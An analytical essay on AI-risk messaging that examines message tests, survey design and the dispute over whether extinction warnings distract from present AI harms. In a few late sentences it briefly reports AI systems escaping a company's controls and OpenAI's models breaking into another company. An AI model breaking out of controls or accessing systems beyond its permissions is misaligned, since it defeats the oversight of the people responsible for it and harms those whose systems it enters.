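The gateway claim can mean two things. Reading about a chatbot that harmed a child might immediately make people more concerned about superintelligence, or it might only make them more receptive to an argument about superintelligence that they hear later. A proper test would give each participant two short texts, the first about a present harm and the second an argument about superintelligence. A survey that shows people only the first text would miss the second effect.

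The researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. The first text would be either about the chatbot or about some neutral use of AI, and the second would be either about superintelligence or neutral. Everyone would then rate their concern about superintelligence from 1 to 10. These averages are made up:

| First text | Second text: neutral | Second text: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
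| Neutral | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Chatbot and child | 4.1 | 4.8 |

The immediate carry-over is the difference between the two groups that never read about superintelligence, 4.1 − 4.0 = 0.1. The gain in receptiveness is

$$(Y_{CS} - Y_{CN}) - (Y_{NS} - Y_{NN})$$

Here $Y$ is a group's average rating. The first letter stands for the first text (chatbot or neutral) and the second for the second text (superintelligence or neutral). The superintelligence text raised concern by 4.8 − 4.1 = 0.7 points among people who had just read about the chatbot and by 4.4 − 4.0 = 0.4 points among the others, so the gain is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

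A campaigner would still need a fifth group, which reads two different texts about superintelligence. If that group averaged 5.0, the campaigner would have done better to talk about superintelligence twice, even though the gateway effect was real. A sixth group could read about the chatbot along with Soares's explanation of why the failure matters for later systems. Comparing it with the group that read only about the chatbot would show how much the explanation adds.

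The experiment would have to be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an immediate carry-over of 0.2 points. Detecting an equal gain in receptiveness would take about twice as many people per group, or nearly 20,000 across the first four groups, because the estimate combines the sampling error of four averages rather than two. A study with a few hundred participants would probably not detect an effect even if the strategy worked.

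The questionnaire should ask about superintelligence before it mentions any other risk, so that the questions don't make the connection for people. It should ask how worried they are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and where AI ranks among the country's problems. An open-ended question about what should be done would show whether they had concluded that nobody should build superintelligence or only that teenagers shouldn't use chatbots. The researchers should also ask the same people about superintelligence some weeks before they read the texts, to find out whether the texts persuade anyone who didn't already take the idea seriously. They should ask again a month afterward, ideally in a survey that looks unrelated.

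Such an experiment pays people to read, so it doesn't measure what they would choose to read on their own. This matters because the main advantage of emphasizing present harms is that people may read about them voluntarily. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a page of headlines and letting them choose what to open. A campaign could go further by choosing at random which towns see its advertisements about chatbots first, then surveying all the towns about superintelligence before the other towns see the advertisements.

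## Which messages about AI move people to act

Two organisations have compared warnings about AI by how likely people are to act on them, and extinction came last in both comparisons. A campaigner could reasonably decide to start with jobs or children as a result, but the findings mostly concern whether a message will hold an audience. They provide little evidence on whether that audience will go on to worry about superintelligence.

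### Seismic's message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from online survey panels answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

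Pollsters call this *best-worst scaling*. It has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because a generous respondent can rate everything as persuasive, whereas here she has to choose. The simplest way to score a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen best} - \text{times chosen worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Suppose ten people all see the same four messages. These numbers are made up:

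| Message | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

This method can show that one message does better than another, but not whether either of them works. The scores add up to zero, because everyone who picks a best message also picks a worst one. If the ten people were then given a petition, the table would look the same whether all of them signed it or none did. Replacing the jobs message with a very dull one would probably raise the extinction score without changing anyone's mind about extinction.

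In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. The three messages about children did about equally well, so a campaigner who chooses that theme runs less risk of picking the wrong wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, which the researchers attribute partly to worries about global security at the time. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower the whole theme's score a lot. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did badly. People chose the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as worst.

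Existential risk had the lowest average. In a summary of the paper, Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in the survey had the chance to do either. The scores therefore reflect people's guesses about what would make them act, or perhaps only what they found striking. For messages about jobs, the gap between the scores and what people would actually do could be large. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

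Seismic's messages about inequality did poorly overall, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to them more strongly. This gives some reason to doubt that campaigners can build on people's resentment of AI as part of a system that is failing them. *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI, quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who expressed that resentment: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Seismic's messages may have been weak, or people may resent something without wanting to campaign about it.

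Seismic has a stake in the subject because it wants the public to press for AI rules. It wrote the paper with staff from the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. But it has no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, since the paper's authors worry about extinction themselves.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026 came closer to measuring action. According to the LessWrong essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the randomised, pre-registered study measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

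A score of 14 on the index doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. If the index expresses each effect as a share of the largest one, its meaning depends on the size of the largest effect, and the essay doesn't give the raw effects. Suppose reading about environmental harms raised the share of people who signed by 20 percentage points. Reading about extinction would then have raised it by 2.8 points, and a campaigner who led with extinction would miss most of the signatures she could have gained. If the environmental effect was only 2 points, the extinction effect was 0.28 points, and choosing the best theme over the worst would gain her fewer than two signatures per 100 readers.

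The figure of "over a quarter" covers all participants. Without a separate figure for each harm, we can't tell whether people who read about extinction signed much less often than the others.

The groups may also have been too small to detect small differences between messages. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, Social Change Lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions. If the finished trial did so evenly, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter of people signing, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The trial could therefore distinguish a very strong message from a very weak one, but it might not show whether the message about job loss or the one about relationship harms led more people to sign.

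The two tests' results on jobs also seem to conflict, since jobs ranked first in the United States but scored only 58 in Britain. Seismic had no environmental theme, so the rankings may conflict less than they appear to. The tests also used different measures, and someone can find a message about jobs the most compelling of four but take no political action on it, like the people in Seismic's focus groups.

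Other evidence suggests that environmental messages can change opinions about AI policy. In an online experiment reported by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. The effects were similar whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.

Social Change Lab said in its proposal that it wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders could use immediately. It also has links to environmental campaigning, because its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Its staff may therefore have been pleased to see environmental harms come first. Random assignment and preregistration limit how much such preferences can affect a result, but they do less to prevent bias in choosing which texts to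 test.

### Anger and children

According to the essay, anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of harms, because the trial assigned which harm people read about but not how angry they felt. People who already hated technology companies might have been both angrier and more willing to sign, whatever they read.

*Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analysed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. People liked and reposted angrier posts more often, and petitions that spread further got more signatures. But among petitions that had spread equally far, the angrier ones had fewer signatures. An angry message about chatbots might therefore reach more people but persuade a smaller share of them to sign. The study is observational, so the angrier petitions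 may have differed in other ways.

The essay's author thinks AI companions for children are an exception to the modest score for relationship harms. The trial didn't test this, and the author's argument relies partly on parents' answers in Seismic's five-country survey. But the author also warns that polls about concern may be a poor guide to what mobilises people. Seismic's message test supports the idea better, because messages about children did well there, including among people who weren't parents.

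### Marches and petitions

According to the essay, real protests fit the trial's results. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead.

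This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because marching takes much more time than signing. The march also wasn't only about extinction. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on AI's existing harms, and the two were represented in equal numbers. The low turnout is therefore almost as much a problem for people who want to mobilise the public around present harms as for those who focus on extinction.

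Petitions about extinction can collect signatures too. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent* asks Congress for binding AI safety legislation and had 29,455 signatures by late October 2026. That is about 16 times the Pennsylvania total, but Care2 is a large petition site that can reach people across the country. The text below the headline also mentions cyberattacks, surveillance of dissidents and companies that want to regulate themselves. Care2 would have to show half its visitors the same petition under a different headline to find out whether "extinction" attracted people or put them off.

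### Why extinction messages do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues' three explanations, about death, exponential growth and personal relevance, come from research on subjects other than AI, but a few results on AI are indirectly relevant to them.

The explanation about death comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview. On this theory, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention, but they then push the thought away. But Seismic's own results make it doubtful that death is the main obstacle, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which would also kill enormous numbers of people, did better than messages about existential risk. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing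 a catastrophe. People who were pushing the thought away would presumably have rated it no higher. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing a message in which AI kills everyone with one in which AI permanently takes control and everyone lives. If thoughts of death are the problem, the second message should do better.

Exponential growth misleads people. If AI's abilities double every six months, they will be 16 times as great after two years. Someone who sees the first doubling and assumes that every six months will add the same amount will expect them to be only five times as great.

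Menon and Zhang's experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether this bias weakens warnings about AI. They gave participants forecasts with dates, so participants didn't have to work out the growth themselves, yet earlier dates still hardly changed policy views. This suggests that poor intuition for growth is not the main obstacle, although participants may not have believed the dates. Poor intuition for growth should also weaken warnings that AI will soon take people's jobs, but messages about jobs did best in Seismic's test.

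Personal relevance is the most plausible of the three explanations, but people describe it in different ways. Trippenbach and colleagues mean that people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own experience. The LessWrong essay attributes a different idea to them, that stories need a hero or a victim, and that extinction leaves nobody to rescue. A story in which a stranger dies from a weapon that AI designed should engage readers under the second idea, because it has a victim, but less so under the first, because few readers have experienced anything like it.

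*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a test in which people found an invented future story about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent more compelling than narratives taken from real news reports. So a danger may hold readers' attention even if it is not documented or close to their own lives. But this was a single story, and it may just have been better written than the others. Research on climate change has also given mixed results on whether making a threat feel closer gets people to act.

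People may also fail to act on warnings about extinction for simpler reasons. They may think extinction is unlikely, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite research showing that most of the public thinks so. Or they may believe the warning but see nothing useful to do. A petition against a data centre concerns one project, which a local council can often refuse, whereas people who read a message about superintelligence usually have to work out for themselves what they could do about it.

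80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, tries to answer that second difficulty in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* The article argues that the US government could stop a race to superintelligence if it made this its top priority, because only a few thousand experts have the necessary knowledge and a handful of factories make the essential machines. An experiment could add that argument and a specific request to an extinction message. If many more people then acted, helplessness would look like a better explanation for inaction than fear of death.

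### Arguing directly

A direct argument for taking extinction seriously can apparently change some people's minds if they spend an hour on it. About 180 people came to the Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

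Among the 89 attendees whose answers Kestin and Soares matched, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one band, because people chose from seven broad bands. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change, in points |
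|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The larger rise among newcomers is encouraging for people who prefer to argue directly, since most of the public are newcomers. But the 15 people in the top row had all chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and only one other matched attendee had heard nothing about it before. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little beforehand, which would produce part of the pattern in the table.

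Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the matched answers overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may feel pressure to report a higher estimate after a talk that argues for one. Both were on stage, and Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

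Similar research predates both message tests. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw articles or videos about extinction from AI. Afterwards, more of them named AI as a possible cause of extinction. This result is mainly of historical interest now, because respondents had heard far less about the idea than people have today. Respondents who answer the same question before and after a video about AI and extinction can also easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

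According to the LessWrong essay, the three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group that warns openly about extinction, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The essay gives this as a reason to keep making the extinction argument in private meetings, but not to the public. That division seems sensible on the evidence so far, because a politician in a meeting can ask questions, as the Harvard audience did, while Seismic's respondents saw a short message next to three others.

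However, a politician can support safety measures without expecting superintelligence to kill anyone, and the politicians who agreed to meet may already have been sympathetic. ControlAI has also worked with video creators to reach the public, but view counts can't show whether viewers came to believe the warning or acted on it.

80,000 Hours recommends that people who fear an AI catastrophe say so candidly to their friends and relatives. It argues that people decide which opinions are sensible partly by listening to those they trust, and it believes that a large shift in attitudes is already under way because more people have spoken up. Trippenbach and colleagues also consider trusted people important, citing research from the 1940s onwards in which conversations with opinion leaders influenced voters more than the mass media did. A direct warning from a friend might therefore succeed where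 a stranger's message fails, and neither message test included friends.

The tests may also be out of date, because both took place before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from people inside AI companies in September 2026. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. An extinction message can now quote him and describe a real escape from a company's controls. In Engagious' focus groups, warnings from AI executives weren't enough to convince conservatives, but an account of the break-in seemed to help.

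### Acting on AI without worrying about superintelligence

A message about jobs or AI's environmental harms can get someone to sign a petition for AI regulation without changing what she thinks about superintelligence. Her signature counts the same as one from someone who has read about extinction, so the number of signatures can't show whether concern about present dangers leads people to take superintelligence risk seriously.

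Neither message test shows whether concern about present harms carries over to superintelligence. Seismic's paper reports no ratings of superintelligence from people who had read about jobs or children, and the LessWrong essay's account of Social Change Lab's results includes nothing about beliefs. In the made-up campaign described earlier, the present-harm message engages 30% of people, and 20% of those carry their concern over. A trial like Social Change Lab's could estimate the first figure but not the second, and Seismic's relative scores can't be used to estimate either.

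Acting on one AI problem does not show that a person has a wider worry about AI. The essay acknowledges that data-centre protesters are fighting over water, power bills and noise, but claims that they are also protesting against AI's profound effect on humanity, "whether they realise it or not". Nobody has measured whether they believe this. Social Change Lab was more cautious about earlier protests. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it described how activists rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. It counted this among protests that remained "disparate and localized" and dealt with specific harms rather than AI's larger risks.

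Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* suggests that campaigners could connect present dangers to superintelligence risk themselves, as the climate movement did when it tied traffic pollution to long-term warming. Seismic put jobs and existential risk in separate themes, so its scores don't show how well a message explaining the link between them would do.

Social Change Lab could easily have added a question about superintelligence after the petition in its trial. With about 430 people per group, a trial like this would have a good chance of detecting a carry-over of half a point on a ten-point scale, but would probably miss a smaller one.

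## The criticism that superintelligence crowds out present harms

Campaigners who lead with extinction may collect fewer signatures than those who lead with jobs. Some researchers who study AI's present harms think that leading with extinction also draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. If they are right, campaigners have a reason to lead with present harms even if doing so leads nobody to worry about superintelligence.

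The claim became prominent in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The four researchers who wrote the paper objected within days. In a reply published by the research group DAIR Institute (2023), they blamed AI's harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, which they had proposed in 2021, but wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, thought the letter's priorities suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

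In June, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) recounts that they compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine attracted investment and weakened the case for regulating AI companies. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), they also feared that it would fuel an AI race between countries and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

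Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", made the case at greater length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of real harm include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accused AI companies of publishing pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They also described the often traumatic work of the contractors who label data to keep chatbots' most toxic output from reaching the public.

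AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, makes a more moderate version of this criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to a style of argument they associate with effective altruism and longtermism. People who make this argument multiply a small probability of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, and the result outweighs any present injustice. Loi et al. conclude that such people can never treat present harms as comparably important.

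Hanna and Bender call rogue machines a fantasy, so for them any attention to existential risk is wasted. Loi and colleagues could accept that some of it is worthwhile. Two people might therefore agree on how much attention existential risk takes from present harms and still disagree about whether that is bad.

### What the warnings might use up

Warnings about extinction could cost present harms the attention of individuals, space in the news, money for research and advocacy, or the time of lawmakers. Each version of the claim needs three premises:

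1. The resource is limited.
2. The warnings use a noticeable amount of it.
3. Present harms would otherwise have received that amount.

The computer scientist Mark Riedl, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, relied on the first premise when he objected that research funding and attention are limited. He is right that they are limited, but the third premise is harder to establish, because a news story about extinction could replace one about football rather than one about deepfakes.

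Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a month, eight of them about present harms. A year later it runs 30 a month, 12 about extinction and 18 about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the number has more than doubled. If the editors would have run 30 AI stories anyway, in the old proportions, 24 would have been about present harms, so coverage of extinction has displaced six of those stories. But if the editors became interested in AI because of extinction risk, their interest has probably led to several more stories about present harms than they would otherwise have run.

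| Resource | What has to happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' attention | People who hear about extinction care less, or read less, about present harms | An experiment that gives some people warnings and then tracks what everyone worries about and reads |
| Space in the news | Editors drop stories about present harms to make room | Fewer such stories in weeks when extinction is in the news, compared with similar weeks when it isn't |
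| Money | Funders choose between the two | Grants that moved from one to the other, or applicants who lost out because priorities changed |
| Lawmakers' time | A committee or agency neglects one to work on the other | Records showing that it delayed or cut work on present harms for this reason |

### Individuals and the news

The evidence on individuals is mostly against the claim that concern about superintelligence crowds out concern about present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe did not clearly reduce how seriously people took those harms. But people can stop reading about biased software while still believing it is a serious problem. The pandemic studies suggest that attention is exhausted more easily than worry, so the claim that superintelligence crowds present harms out of the news should be tested separately.

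The best-known attempt is a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk. He looked at Google searches around the spring of 2023, when the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement made news. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after that spring than in the months before.

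The increase alone doesn't refute the distraction claim, because ChatGPT had made people curious about almost everything to do with AI. Grunewald therefore built a simple statistical model that adjusted for general interest in AI, and estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. These are the other four, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals:

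| Search | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

None of these effects is large, since an effect of 0.3 would take a topic from its typical level to about its 62nd percentile. Grunewald concluded that attention to existential risk had not reduced interest in present harms, with copyright as the one possible exception. He points out that copyright is a poor measure because most of the subject has nothing to do with AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" also excludes zero, so his results support the distraction claim slightly more than he acknowledged.

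Both increases could come from the way journalists cover warnings about extinction, which would not comfort the critics. A journalist needs someone to disagree with the warning, and Bender is an obvious person to call. Grunewald found that Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the industry, all gained Twitter followers faster during or soon after that spring. But people who look Bender up because she thinks the warnings are nonsense may never read about wrongful arrests, so she could become better known without drawing more attention to the people she wants to help.

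Grunewald calls the search evidence weak because something he didn't measure could have driven several of these searches at once. He also measured what people searched for rather than what editors published, so the claim that superintelligence crowds present harms out of the news remains largely untested.

Later search data are only a little more informative. Searches for "AI regulation" rose when the press covered Adam Raine's death, which suggests that two years of warnings about extinction hadn't prevented a present harm from becoming a major story. Counting stories about bias, deepfakes and chatbots before and after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would be more useful, because the break-in put loss of control in the news and nobody timed it to suit a campaign. If coverage of these subjects fell sharply and then recovered, that would be good evidence of distraction.

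### Money for research and advocacy

Grunewald also looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on AI ethics. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the wave of warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

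This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but weaker evidence against the distraction claim as a whole. Ford was already committed to the subject and was not choosing between DAIR and a laboratory that studies superintelligence. The groups most at risk would be small ones that were turned down by less committed funders, and they don't appear in a list of successful grants. Grunewald's data end in 2023, and he acknowledges that grants can take months to award and that funders' priorities may take even longer to change.

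Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. This is far more than Ford gave to either group, but it doesn't show that AI safety took money away from work on present harms. If a donor who fears extinction hadn't spent the money on AI, she might have spent it on preventing pandemics, and she probably wouldn't have given it to the Algorithmic Justice League.

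Competition is more plausible when one organisation pays for both kinds of work from a fixed budget. A government research agency that funds a project on controlling future AI may have less money for studies of welfare algorithms, and an AI company's safety team faces a similar choice. Loi and colleagues looked at the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising on 29 August 2025 and found substantial hiring for work on speculative scenarios, but fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society. They call this a qualitative impression, and one day's advertisements can't show whether research jobs on societal effects were ever more common.

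Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the distraction claim, but they concede that there may be some trade-offs between work on present harms and work on existential risk. A researcher who removes bias from training data reduces a present harm but, on some accounts of existential risk, does nothing to prevent extinction, so someone has to decide how many people do each kind of work.

### The time of lawmakers

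The critics' best example of warnings about extinction distracting governments comes from the UK. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they weren't dismissing problems such as bias, but thought existing national and international processes could handle them better. Swoboda and colleagues accept this, since a global summit is a natural place to discuss a global threat. But the explanation is reassuring only if those processes are actually dealing with bias.

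In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and left bias, one of the critics' main concerns, outside its remit. The institute continued to work on AI systems that don't exist yet. That July, according to Loi and colleagues, it announced an international project on keeping such systems under control, on the grounds that today's methods probably won't be enough.

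The new remit gave more prominence to fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too. The government also wanted AI investment and good relations with the Trump administration, which was hostile to work on bias. Those reasons probably explain the decision to drop bias better than fear of superintelligence does. Critics who call the decision a distraction would need some sign that officials cut the work on bias to make room for work on extinction risk.

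Loi and colleagues point to a US fellowship programme, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI policy. The placement shows that a funder worried about existential risk gained access to an important office. But only one of the nine forums was about long-term and doomsday risks, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

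Hanna and Bender were also unimpressed by the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in summer 2023, which they thought hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real risks. But the commitments included research on bias and privacy, and because they were voluntary for every kind of risk, people who feared extinction had as much reason to be disappointed.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of more powerful systems. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that minimising existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones would divert "valuable resources and legislative attention". She called the order "quite comprehensive". It suggests that officials could address both kinds of danger at once, though President Trump revoked it in January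 2025.

Sætra and Danaher report that Joanna Bryson, a professor of AI ethics, suspected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk was meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. The Act still became law the year after the statement, and it included rules for AI in hiring and policing as well as separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

California provides the clearest evidence against the claim that concern about superintelligence distracts from present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised ones. On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower frontier-AI law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.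 Two weeks later he signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

So California's legislature passed both kinds of law in one session. That October, Newsom did veto two other bills on present harms, a stricter one on children's chatbots and one that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. He said both were too broad, an objection with no obvious connection to superintelligence. However, California's legislature is full-time and well resourced, and a part-time legislature with few staff might have had to choose between the two kinds of law.

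### Replies to the critics

One of the critics, Narayanan, has changed his mind. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in April 2025, he wrote publicly that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had already been saying so in talks and podcasts for more than a year, so the paper wasn't what persuaded him. He thought that since Biden's order, people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though the two groups were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he still disagrees with most people who fear superintelligence, but it is one expert's reading of American politics rather than a measurement.

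Price makes a different objection to *Nature*'s editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has perhaps three serious accidents a year among some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights. Price treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. He concludes that *Nature*'s editors needed extraordinary confidence to call warnings from leading AI scientists "fearmongering", and he doubts they had the expertise to justify such confidence.

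Loi and colleagues would object that nobody can supply the probability. They think a survey of experts' guesses about an unprecedented event deserves less trust than a record of plane crashes. Price answers this sort of worry with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and their managers still should have listened. But the engineers knew the seals far better than anyone knows superintelligence, as Price partly concedes.

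His argument also doesn't depend on the endless future generations that Loi and colleagues find suspicious. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The 1% may be badly wrong, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for the danger to be trivial.

None of this rules out that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Even if extinction is a real danger, warnings about it could still keep a committee from hearing a wrongly arrested man. Price has answered the editorial's dismissal of existential risk, but most of the distraction claim doesn't depend on that dismissal.

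Other writers have argued that people don't have to choose between addressing present harms and preparing for superintelligence. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that technology is often path-dependent, meaning that decisions made now can restrict later choices. A country that lets companies use AI in welfare offices without explaining the AI's decisions may find it harder to demand explanations when the systems are more powerful.

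In August 2023 Brauner and Chan, who had both volunteered to help write the Center for AI Safety's statement and collect signatures, went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* and argued that the two kinds of risk have common causes. One is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. In their example, a health system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a stand-in for need. Less money had historically gone to Black patients, so the system discriminated against them. The other causes are competition and weak accountability, as when Dutch tax officials relied on AI risk profiles and pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty with false accusations of fraud.

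The second pair of causes probably offers more common ground than the first. A better measure of need could fix the health system but would do little to help control a superintelligence. But rules that force an organisation to let outsiders inspect its AI could help both a Dutch family and someone who fears extinction. Brauner and Chan's proposals include independent audits, public monitoring of large uses of computing power, human oversight of critical decisions, and more public money for research outside the industry.

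Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing from corporate risk management. A chemical company might face spills this year and the collapse of its business model in 20 years. Its executives would spend on each in proportion to the risk, rather than ask which one distracts from the other. This is sensible advice for a company with one board and one budget, but AI policy has neither. Many of the people arguing about AI policy also don't accept that anyone can measure the two risks on the same scale.

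Sætra and Danaher acknowledge this difficulty. Bender has said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Timnit Gebru has linked their ideas to eugenics. Neither is likely to work with them on a risk matrix. A narrower proposal from Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas might have better prospects, because the two sides could still think badly of each other and would only need to cooperate on a few policies that both already want, such as algorithm audits and bans on some military uses of AI.

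### Whose interests the warnings serve

The charge that talk of extinction benefits AI companies could be true even if such talk distracts nobody from present harms, because warning that a machine could end humanity also advertises how powerful it is. In May 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted Bender calling such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company, which makes at least some of those claims harder to call unsubstantiated, though no less useful as publicity.

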